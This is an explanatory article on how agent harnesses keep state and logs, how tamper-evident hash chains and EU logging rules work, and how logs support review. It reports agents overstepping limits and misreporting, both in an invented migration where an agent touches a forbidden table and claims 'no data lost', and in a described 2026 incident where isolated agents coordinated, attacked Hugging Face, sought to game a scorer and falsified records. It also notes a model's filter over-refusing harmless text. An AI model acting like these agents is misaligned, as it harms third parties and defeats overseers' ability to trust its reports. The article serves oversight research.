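| Count the same thing only once | The agent reread a file, and its total came out 65 too high | Do not add a table's rows again when the agent checks its row count |
| State the coverage of every total | The agent added the latest number a second time | Write "through event 266" |

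The first requirement had a large effect. In a different task, with information spread over several files, agents scored 0.20 when the view listed only file names and 1.00 when it also included the files' contents. Agents with the full history also scored 1.00.

The coverage requirement came from five failed runs on the chain of 120 files. In all five, the view contained the correct total, but the agent had also seen the latest file in its recent steps and added its number again. The researchers added a line stating which files the total included. All five chains then succeeded, and five that had succeeded before still did. On the full set of 30 chains, the score rose from 25 to 29 with the planted errors still in place.

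These results don't show how much each requirement matters on its own. The researchers fixed problems one after another, on tasks they already knew, and never tested the finished system with just one requirement removed.

A fold is also harder to write when tool results are in ordinary prose. In a version of the chain with 60 files, the numbers appeared in sentences, and the standard program found none of them. A program written for those particular sentences succeeded in all three runs. So did a small language model that extracted the numbers. A larger model succeeded in only two, even after several repairs, because its safety filter had refused about 37 of 85 batches of harmless text. The larger model also once reported a value of 41 that was in none of the files, so a program that extracts values with a model should check each one against the source text.

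### What independent tests add

All of these results come from tasks that the system's developers wrote and from one company's models. The researchers repeatedly revised the system on chains from the same generator, so they treat their statistics as descriptive. They also turned off extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, and this could matter a lot.

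Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a similar task. The models received a list of words with a number for each, and had to update a running sum as new words arrived one at a time. Without thinking, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of the sequences entirely right by the fifteenth update. When the researchers planted wrong sums in the earlier answers, the models made more new mistakes. A scratchpad could cause the same problem, since the agent keeps rereading its own totals.

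Thinking helped substantially. With thinking, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at the hundredth update with a history full of wrong answers as with a history with none. When models had to add many numbers in a single answer, GPT-5 with thinking could handle 2,176 of them at least 80% of the time, while several large models without thinking could not handle more than six.

An agent with thinking switched on might therefore manage the chain of 120 files from its full history, which would remove much of the view's advantage. But Sinha and colleagues gave the models the numbers in a tidy list, while the agent in the chain task had to gather them from across its history. They also report that thinking models still became less accurate over many updates. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between views and full histories with thinking switched on.

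The finding about retrieval and summaries has better independent support. In *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), models read simulated conversations about everyday spending and then answered questions such as how much the user had spent in total. With two conversations, retrieval scored 81%, and a method that kept a running summary without knowing the questions in advance scored 83%. With 500 conversations, retrieval scored 6% and the summary method scored 3%.

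The researchers also trained a small model to maintain a structured set of memory entries as it read. It scored 87% with two conversations and 25% with 500, which is better than the competing methods but still poor. Much of the improvement came from training on this kind of task. A version without that training scored 12% with 500 conversations, no better than the best competing method.

The trained model's mistakes show why a program should do the sums where possible. With 50 conversations, the model gave 57 wrong answers, and the researchers traced 37 of them to faulty memory entries. In one entry, the model recorded the total of two purchases, 145.50 and 25.99, as 166.49 instead of 171.49. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the model's totals with totals computed by a program. A program would have added these amounts correctly, but it would still have had to find them in the conversation.

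Zeng and colleagues compared several ways of managing context on their office and data tasks, each with 128,000 tokens of material. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Display of remaining context | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Files for the agent's own notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
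| Agent writes code to call the tools | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Notes helped two of the models and seem to have hurt the third, so the scratchpad's perfect score on the chain may not carry over to weaker models or messier work. Each figure comes from 75 test cases, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two cases.

The last method helped all three models and also raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 34.0% to 40.0%. The agent writes a short program that calls the tools, processes their results and returns only the answer. In one task, the program went through every page of a shop's product list and returned only the products with low stock. Like a fold, the program counts with ordinary code and keeps the raw results out of the context. But the agent writes the code after it knows the task, so it could use alternating signs if the task required them. The code may be wrong, though,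 and a reviewer has to check a new program in every run.

### Combining a log with state in the context

Several recent designs keep a full record and also give the agent a compact account of the run. They differ mainly in who writes that account.

In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026), a program called Ledger records what a coding agent has read, changed and tried, and puts a compact view of that record at the end of the context, the best place for caching. Before each command runs, Ledger checks it against the record and can step in if the agent is about to repeat itself. None of this needs an extra model call. *LedgerAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to customer service. It stores the results of successful lookups in a fixed format and checks each proposed change against them and the company's policy. Most of the remaining failures were actions the agent never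 took or details it filled in wrongly, which a record of past results cannot prevent.

This kind of check could have protected `invoices`. If the fold had stored the user's rule as a list of forbidden tables, the harness could have refused the command at 11:26:40 even though the agent no longer had the rule in its context. But a model or a person would have to turn "never touch the invoices table" into that list, and either could get it wrong.

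In *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the agent itself records its current problem, findings, decisions, related files and unfinished work. Fixed rules then copy the latest entries into a short brief, so no model has to summarise them. Older entries leave the brief but remain in storage. If the agent keeps rereading the same file or shows other signs of trouble, the harness starts a separate session that searches all the records for anything the agent has overlooked.

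With Claude Sonnet 5, this gave better results than Claude Code alone on three sets of coding tasks, but not on every measure:

| Measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of related code changes fully completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Checks passed on related imports, calls and documentation | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Average reward on five long tasks | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| Bugs fixed in sequences of related issues | 35.1% | 39.5% |
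| Working features broken in those sequences | 16 | 23 |

The first two percentages match 5 and 6 chains out of 17, so the improvement between them may be a single chain. The agent also broke more features that had worked before, which a user might mind more than an unfixed bug. Besides the brief, the system adds reminders, the separate sessions and searches for affected files, so we can't tell from the totals how much the brief contributed.

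Zou and colleagues call one of the records an event log, but the agent writes its entries, so they are self-reports and can't replace a log that the harness writes.

*StateM* (2026) describes a system that lets both users and agents inspect its stored states and working procedures. With it, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, compared with a reference score of 83.1%. The system also checks each move from one stage of the work to the next, so the result isn't evidence for the shared view in particular.

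The designs also treat old text differently. *LongHarness* (2026) adds a record of evidence, conclusions and remaining budgets to the context but keeps the entire history there too. If the history outgrows the context window, the provider rejects the request and the run ends. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) shows the agent a dashboard of the pieces in its context and lets it move any of them to an archive, from which it can recover the exact text. The agent can therefore reverse a bad decision about what to remove, but only if it later realises that it needs the missing piece, and the migration's agent had no reason to look for a rule about `invoices` after the first compaction.

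### Choosing between notes and a view

A team that only wants the agent to finish its task should probably try notes first. Setting them up takes one instruction, they cost less than the view on the chain task, and they can cover work that nobody anticipated. A fold takes time to write and test, and it may count the wrong thing.

Notes are the agent's own reports, though, so a reviewer who reads "41 tables finished" still has to count the successful commands to check the claim. A fold over the log does this counting, and anyone with the log can repeat it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote a separate program to recompute the values and totals from the raw files of five runs, and it found no differences.

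Once a team has built a fold for the observer, showing the result to the agent costs little extra. The provider has to process some text again each time the view changes, but the harness doesn't have to update it often. On chains of 60 files, the cost per run fell from 66 to 55 cents when the harness updated the view every 20 steps instead of every 5. All the runs succeeded, but there were only three for each interval, and the task may have been too easy to reveal any harm from an outdated view.

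The two methods can also check each other. The migration's agent could keep notes while the harness computes a count from the log. If the notes list 41 finished tables and the fold gives 40, the harness can alert the observer immediately. The agent may have counted a table whose copy failed, or the fold may have missed a command that the agent ran in an unusual way. Either error is easier to resolve during the run than afterwards.

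## What a log leaves out and how far it can be trusted

A fold can add up every event correctly and still give the wrong total if the log is faulty. A faulty log can mislead reviewers too. Suppose the log of the database migration contains no command that touched a table called `salaries`. The agent may have left the table alone, the harness may have failed to record a command that did touch it, or someone may have deleted the record.

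### Completeness, accuracy and integrity

A log is complete if it contains every event that matters to the reader's question. It is accurate if each record was true when the program wrote it. It has integrity if nobody has changed or removed anything since. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, as in these invented cases from the migration:

| What happens | Complete? | Accurate when written? | Unchanged since? |
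|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a clean-up script that opens its own database connection and deletes 300 old invoices. The harness records only that the script ran and succeeded. | No | Yes | Yes |
| A bug makes the harness record every command's permission as "read only", although the agent can write to all tables. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A week later, the engineer who gave the agent too much access changes the permission in event 1180 to "all tables except invoices". | Yes | Yes | No |

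The harness bug and the engineer's edit would lead a reviewer to much the same wrong conclusion, that the agent had got around a limit. But a check for tampering would catch only the edit.

Completeness depends on the question. The clinic project's short log, for example, was complete enough for tracking tasks but not for reviewing code.

Whether a record is accurate depends on what the reader takes it to show. Suppose `migrate` prints "48,210 rows copied" when it copied only 48,000, and event 1181 records that output. The event is accurate as a record of what the command printed, but not as a count of the rows copied. The harness can observe only the printed text, so the event is good evidence of what the command reported and weaker evidence of what happened in the database. An agent can also create false records deliberately, as some did in the 2026 Hugging Face incident by faking tool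 calls.

### What logging designs tend to miss

Wang and colleagues surveyed 16 studies of how to produce agent logs, including AgentTrace and AgentSight. The designs commonly record inputs, outputs, times and token counts, but they record permissions, reasoning and the links between agents less consistently. This is probably because inputs and outputs already pass through the harness, whereas someone has to attach the permission to each action, and reasoning can be logged only if the model exposes it.

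Links between agents are easy to lose even when each agent's log is good. Suppose the migration agent hands its last 20 tables to a subagent, which then migrates `invoices`. One log contains the handover message and the other contains the command. Unless both include a shared identifier, the reviewer may not be able to tell which message led to the command. If only some of several handovers mentioned the `invoices` rule, the reviewer would need to know this to decide which agent was at fault.

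The survey also found that most designs build logging into the agent's own software. A smaller group records the agent's activity from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system, and only a few do both. A log kept by the agent's software would not record what the clean-up script did, while an outside log might record the deletion but not why the agent had run the script.

These findings concern designs in research papers, so companies' own systems may be better or worse. The comparison also covers only what each design is meant to record, and a harness with a field for every kind of information can still lose events in a crash.

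### Recorded reasoning

A reviewer who finds the command on `invoices` will want to know why the agent ran it. They can check the model's reasoning just before the command, but it may be missing, summarised or inaccurate about why the model acted.

The harness can log only the reasoning that the provider returns, and some providers return none, a summary or an encrypted version. Watson, one of the tools in the survey, tries to reconstruct the likely reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that the result is an inference, not something the agent produced. A reviewer should store it separately from the original records, because the two can look very similar.

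A summary of the model's reasoning may leave out the sentence that matters. For example, the full reasoning might be "The user excluded `invoices`, but it is on the list, so I'll include it," while the summary reads "Continuing with the next table." A reader with only the summary couldn't tell whether the agent ignored a rule it still had, as the full reasoning shows, or had lost the rule in compaction.

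Even complete reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that the reasons in the text are not what led the model to act. The log can't show whether this is the case, because it contains the text and the action but no evidence that one led to the other. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the same point about audit trails in general, which can establish the order of events but not that one caused another.

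A tester can get closer to the cause of an agent's action by running the model again. If the agent wrote that it migrated `invoices` because the table was on its list, the tester can fork the run shortly before the command, remove `invoices` from the list and see what the agent does. If it still migrates the table in most repetitions, the stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete. If it leaves the table alone, the list mattered, although the agent may have had other reasons.

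### Storage and sampling

Some gaps in a log are deliberate. Text is cheap to store, though teams often give cost as their reason for leaving things out. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) cites a price of $0.50 per gigabyte for sending logs to Amazon's CloudWatch. At that price, the migration's 3 MB log would cost less than a fifth of a cent, and a company with 1,000 such runs a day would pay about $45 a month. If its harness stored the whole context of every call instead of storing each piece of text once, the bill would be about $2,160 (illustrative figures). A team that wants to save money should therefore look for repeated text before it drops any events.

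Sampling reduces the amount of data stored by keeping only some runs. If a tracing service picks 10% of runs at random when they start, there is a 90% chance that it keeps nothing from the migration. It could instead wait until each run finishes and keep every run that was slow or contained an error. That is better for finding faults, but the service might still discard the migration run, because the command on `invoices` succeeded.

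He and Yu prove that any summary or selection that loses information must leave some questions unanswerable. If a summary loses information, at least two different logs produce the same summary. Someone who has only that summary can't tell which of the two it came from, so they can't reliably answer the question "Was it the first of these two logs?"

Records can also expire before anyone needs them. Cloudflare keeps traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan. If the finance team notices the damage to `invoices` two weeks later, when it closes the month's accounts, the trace will be gone. Cloudflare can send traces to a company's own storage, but the company has to set this up beforehand.

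### Redaction and default settings

Messages and tool results can contain passwords and personal data. A table of invoices, for example, probably includes customers' names and bank details. Teams therefore redact logs by removing or masking sensitive text. A cautious filter might delete everything users type, including the rule about `invoices`.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting a hash or a redacted summary in the main log, with a pointer to a fuller record that fewer people can open. The hash can be useful even if the full text no longer exists. If the user claims to have written "Never touch the invoices table," the reviewer can hash that sentence and compare the result with the hash in event 42. A match makes it practically certain that event 42 contained exactly those words. A mismatch proves much less, because even a missing full stop would cause one.

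Hashing is a poor way to hide short or predictable text. Anyone can compute the hashes of all 100 million eight-digit account numbers and look for a match. A team can prevent this by including a secret key in the calculation, but then only someone with the key can do the reviewer's check.

Sometimes a log lacks content because the software records none by default and no developer turned recording on. Cloudflare's *Agent traces for Think, Flue, and AI SDK instrumented by Agents SDK* describes a wrapper for the AI SDK, a programming library, that works this way. The wrapper has separate settings for messages and for tool arguments and results. With only the tool setting on, the migration's reviewer would see the command on `invoices` but not the user's rule against it. Turning on the message setting after the damage would help only with later runs.

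A log can at least show where its gaps are. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the logging and retention policy itself, and He and Yu include known blind spots in their formal description of each set-up. In the migration, an event reading "user message, 31 characters, text withheld" would let the reviewer see that the user had written something at 09:05 and ask the user for it.

### Logging duties in the EU

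European law will limit how much a company can leave out of the logs of some systems. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires systems that the law classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to the monitoring of its operation by the organisation that uses it.

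Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify whether to log prompts, permissions or reasoning. It also has no rule about protecting the log from later changes.

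Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires a provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, and Article 19 lets other laws, especially data protection law, set a different period. Six months is about 26 times as long as Cloudflare's paid plan keeps traces, so a company couldn't rely on that storage alone.

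None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. The opening recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision. The amended law still requires providers to keep the logs, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the text as amended in July 2026.

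An agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, though a coding agent that migrates a database normally would not. For high-risk systems, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply. Many serious failures come from how people and the system work together, for example when it is unclear who should check a result. A log might show that a loan officer clicked "approve" without showing whether they had seen the agent's warning. This is the paper's interpretation of Article 12, whose wording is general enough that a regulator could accept less.

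The amended law also lets the EU's AI Office order an operator to retain any data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, though an order can't recover traces that have already expired. The text on EUR-Lex limits this power mainly to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and to very large online platforms and search engines.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

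A retention rule ensures that a log exists, but not that it is still the log the harness wrote. A hash chain makes later changes detectable by computing each record's fingerprint from both the record and the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is record number *i*, h_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The program by Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, and starts from the word "GENESIS".

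SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so suppose that H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of copied rows and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1. Here is an invented log of four records, with the fingerprints before and after someone changes the row count for `invoices` to 0:

| Record | Rows copied | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
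|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `refunds` | 900 | 907 | 907 |
| 2. `invoices` | 48,210, changed to 0 | 559 | 349 |
| 3. `suppliers` | 3,100 | 013 | 543 |
| 4. `taxes` | 75 | 166 | 876 |

For record 2, the original calculation is 7 × 907 + 48,210 = 54,559, which gives a fingerprint of 559. With 0 rows, it is 7 × 907 = 6,349, which gives 349. Record 3's fingerprint is calculated from record 2's, so it changes too, and so does record 4's.

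If the editor changes only the row count, a checking program finds that record 2 should have the fingerprint 349 but has 559. If the editor also replaces 559 with 349, the mismatch moves to record 3. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every fingerprint from record 2 to the end of the log.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do this instantly, and the result is a valid chain that ends in 876. The reviewer can detect the change only if someone else has a copy of the original last fingerprint, 166.

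Deleting the end of the log is easier still. If someone removes records 3 and 4, the remaining chain ends in 559 and passes every check. Recomputing the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest, but only if the reviewer also knows the last fingerprint or the number of records from another source.

The three-digit function can miss some edits. If the editor changed 48,210 rows to 49,210, the last three digits would stay the same and the chain would not reveal the change. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same one.

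A hash chain fingerprints false records the same way as true ones, however good the hash function. It also can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. If the agent ran the clean-up script between `refunds` and `invoices`, the script's deletions would be missing from the log, but the fingerprints would still match.

### Signed batches and outside checkpoints

He and Yu combined a hash chain with signatures and copies held elsewhere. They designed the system for records that ordinary online services produce and AI agents read, and did not test it on logs of agent runs, but its integrity checks could work there too:

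1. The program that produces the records numbers them and groups them into batches, with 256 records in each by default.
2. It computes a fingerprint for the batch, which also depends on the previous batch's fingerprint, and signs it with a secret key.
3. A separate program, the collector, checks the signature, the numbering and the link to the previous batch. It then stores the whole batch or rejects it.
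4. At intervals, the collector sends a signed checkpoint, containing the latest fingerprint and record number, to independent storage.
5. When someone queries the log, a verifier repeats the checks and labels the relevant range "complete", "truncated", "tampered" or "gap".

He and Yu altered the stored data in 500 trials, for instance by changing, deleting or cutting off records, and the system detected every case. The mathematics predicts this, so the result mainly shows that their program implements the mathematics correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover a stolen signing key or a compromised producer, which should worry a reviewer most if the agent can reach the program that writes the log.

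Protecting the log takes little storage or time. The signatures, fingerprints and checkpoints add an average of 0.672 bytes per record, or about 1 KB for the migration's 1,440 events (an illustrative figure). Preparing and signing a record takes about 0.27 microseconds.

That storage figure assumes one checkpoint every 1,024 records. A busy online service can produce that many in well under a second, but the migration would reach its first checkpoint at about minute 128 and end before a second. The agent changes `invoices` at about minute 147, so no outside copy would cover that event for the rest of the run. With a checkpoint every 100 events, one would follow within about three minutes (illustrative figures). Setting the interval in minutes makes more sense for slow runs, as does adding a checkpoint when the run ends.

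The checks can also support a claim that something did not happen. For the reviewer who found no command on `salaries`, He and Yu would require valid signatures, an unbroken chain, no missing record numbers, a known record format and a matching outside checkpoint. If these all hold, the reviewer can conclude that the harness's logging observed and accepted no such command.

In a test of He and Yu's system, agents investigating a fault in one service had to establish whether a neighbouring healthy service had also failed. With ordinary logs, they wrongly blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases. With the system, they made no such mistake in 60 cases, and the verifier correctly certified all 60. In another 30 trials, the researchers cut network connections so that records went missing. The verifier labelled 28 of these trials "gap", 2 "truncated" and none "complete". He and Yu ran these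 tests themselves, and the agents used models from 2024.

But the conclusion covers only events the logging could observe. A lost record leaves a gap in the numbering only if the program had already numbered it. The clean-up script could have emptied `salaries` through its own connection, and the verifier would still correctly report that the log was complete.

### A writer the agent cannot control

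He and Yu assume that the logging program and its signing key are kept in a protected place. A coding agent on a developer's computer may not meet this condition. If the harness and the agent's shell commands run under the same user account, the agent may be able to edit the log file, stop the logging or read the key.

The remedy is to run the logging program under a different account or on a different machine, and to let the agent's environment send events but not change or delete old ones. Anthropic's Managed Agents similarly keeps the session log outside the sandbox. This separation would not stop the engineer in the earlier example, who may well have administrator rights over both the environment and the log, so protecting the log from the team requires someone outside the team.

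Protecting the log also doesn't make the tools' output true. Suppose the agent can't get `migrate` to work and replaces it with a short script that prints "success, 48,210 rows copied". A well-protected logging program would record that output exactly, sign it and add it to the chain. An agent might write such a script without meaning to mislead, perhaps as a stand-in for testing, and then never remove it.

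### Copies held by someone else

A copy of the latest SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes but can only show that the log has changed, while a copy of the log can also show what it contained before. Keeping full copies elsewhere is more expensive and puts any personal data in a second place, so a team might send out fingerprints every few minutes and a full copy once a day.

Who holds a log matters more than its format. A copy on another server is little use if the same administrator can change both. Ojewale and colleagues mention external timestamping services and a neutral organisation that keeps a shared ledger for several companies. A company can also publish a signed reference to a record, with a few harmless details, so that outsiders can later verify the record without seeing all of the company's data.

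A simpler option for a small team is to have the harness email the latest fingerprint to the user every ten minutes during the migration. The user has good reason to keep the emails, because they would help show whether anyone had edited the log after the damage to `invoices`. This would not work if the engineer could also delete the user's email.

### Records from the affected systems

If the harness recorded something incorrectly, only evidence from outside the harness can show the error. Recomputing totals from the same log, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp did, can find mistakes in the calculation but not in the records. The best outside source is usually the system the agent acted on. Many databases can keep their own record of changes, an email server logs the messages it accepts, and a code-hosting service stores the changes it receives.

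For the migration, a reviewer could compare the harness's log with the database's (invented cases):

| Harness log | Database log | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| `invoices` migrated, 48,210 rows | 48,210 rows written at the same time | The command did what it reported |
| `invoices` migrated, 48,210 rows | No rows written | The output was false, or the command used another database |
| Clean-up script finished | 300 rows deleted from `invoices` | The harness did not see what the script did |
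| No command on `salaries` | Rows in `salaries` changed by the agent's account | A record is missing, or someone else used the account |

This comparison needs some preparation. The agent should have its own database account, because otherwise the reviewer can't tell its changes from an engineer's. The two logs' clocks must agree closely enough for the reviewer to match events, or each command must include an identifier that both logs store. The agent must not have permission to edit the database's log or switch it off. The team also has to check how long the database keeps its records, which may be less time than the team keeps the harness's log.

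Databases also often record changes but not reads. If the agent copied customers' bank details into a message without changing the table, the database's log might contain nothing about it. To record reads, the team would have to turn on a more detailed audit log, which uses more storage and may contain sensitive data.

The reviewer can't use the database to confirm what the user told the agent, because the database never received that message. To check event 42, the reviewer would need the model provider's stored requests, if they still exist.

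## How logs support later review of agent behaviour

A reviewer usually starts from an outcome, such as a damaged database table, and works back to its cause. A long log has enough detail to support several explanations, and someone who just browses it will tend to find the one they expected. It helps to decide on the question and the method before reading much of the log.

### Reviewing the migration

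Suppose the finance team notices the damage to `invoices` two days after the database migration. An engineer could review it in six steps (the details are invented):

1. Fix the question. "What went wrong?" could go on forever. "Did an agent change `invoices` after the user had forbidden it, and was the rule in its context at the time?" has an answer, and it tells the engineer which records to collect.
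2. Select the runs. The user blames the migration, but the engineer searches the database's own log for every account that wrote to `invoices` that week. There are two, because another agent adds late-payment fees overnight. The engineer needs the logs of both.
3. Rebuild the timeline. The engineer merges the harness logs with the database's log. The user gave the rule at 09:05, the first compaction came at 09:50 and the agent copied 48,210 rows at 11:26. The database also recorded 300 deletions at 11:41, which nobody had complained about.
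4. Trace the outcome to the decision behind it. From the copied rows, the engineer follows the "cause" fields back to the model's request, and from there to the context it had received, which lacked the rule. The deletions lead to a clean-up script, so they came from a separate decision.
5. Check the agent's account against the effects. Its final report reads "All 60 tables migrated, no data lost". The first half is right, but the deletions contradict the second.
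6. State what remains unknown. The log can't show whether the agent would have left `invoices` alone if the summary had kept the rule, since agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context. The engineer also can't tell whether the agent knew that the script would delete anything.

The overnight agent turns out to have done nothing wrong, but the engineer could establish that only by including its run in the review. Including every run is easy when there are two, but when there are tens of thousands, reviewers have to choose which ones to read, and that choice can determine what they find.

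### Access to the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires agents to exploit a specific flaw in a program. Agents that were supposed to be isolated began exchanging messages, and many attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

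The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, why the agents acted as they did, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

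The review had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' unsanctioned message board. Its 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

### How the investigators chose and dated the runs

For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the search found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched again and found six, then ran a larger check that suggested the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

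For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, collecting the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. It found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The researchers repeated their test with another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely writer of six more.

METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity because some are incomplete. In a sample of 100, a result of 99 is compatible with a true share of about 95%, so "well over" may be slightly generous, but the improvement on 30% is beyond doubt.

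The transcripts also had no time field for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate when each one happened. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any.

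### How the investigators read the transcripts

Nobody could have read the transcripts in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. As an illustration, if a typical transcript has 5 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read it.

The model searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, helping other agents or trying to warn a human. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Agents running the same model then studied the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports. The researchers read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

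The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers did not have time to use much of the findings from three of the sweeps. Faster models would not have helped, because people still had to read the reports.

### What the logs showed that scores could not

A benchmark score shows whether an agent produced the right answer, but not how. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They did not use those answers because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have cheated its way to a perfect score and been taken for an excellent hacker.

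The logs showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that OpenAI first said the models were after the benchmark's solutions. METR had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was information about the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%, according to these labels. The researchers did not check the labels in detail and found the two motives hard to separate.

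Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One decided the attack was malicious and refused to take part. A few briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

METR could also follow a decision from one agent to another. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had set up the board posted that access to Hugging Face might be useful. Another agent took up the idea a day later and made the first real progress. The researchers think they know which agent passed the assignment on, based on a name in the second agent's reasoning. With so many agents sharing a board, a reviewer needs a record of which message led to which action, and these transcripts did not have one.

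### What the investigators could not establish

METR describes the limits of its review. Some agents had communicated in places the researchers had no copy of, and restarts had erased parts of many transcripts. The agents had also falsified some of the records. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones.

METR is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones because the AI models it used as readers were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The readers' accounts also tended to reflect the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, and the reader's account did not make clear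 that this was deceptive. A second reader's response was that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

The researchers also couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They could read what the agents had done but couldn't test what would have changed the agents' behaviour. They don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or whether those agents would otherwise have succeeded in cheating.

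### OpenAI's report and the critics

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, it is 38 pages long, compared with 91 for METR's, and covers the whole two months of the incident in less depth. It also covers why the safeguards failed and what OpenAI plans to change, which were outside METR's remit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agents were thinking.

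The two reports are not fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's findings and METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some of the technical timeline. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions by the attackers, is more useful as a check because it comes from the side that was attacked. It matches METR's transcripts in dating the agents' loss of access to 13 July.

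Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, made the most pointed objection to the terms. He told the newspaper that the outsiders had covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. After 13 July the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, which he considers more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. METR does not dispute that this was outside its scope.

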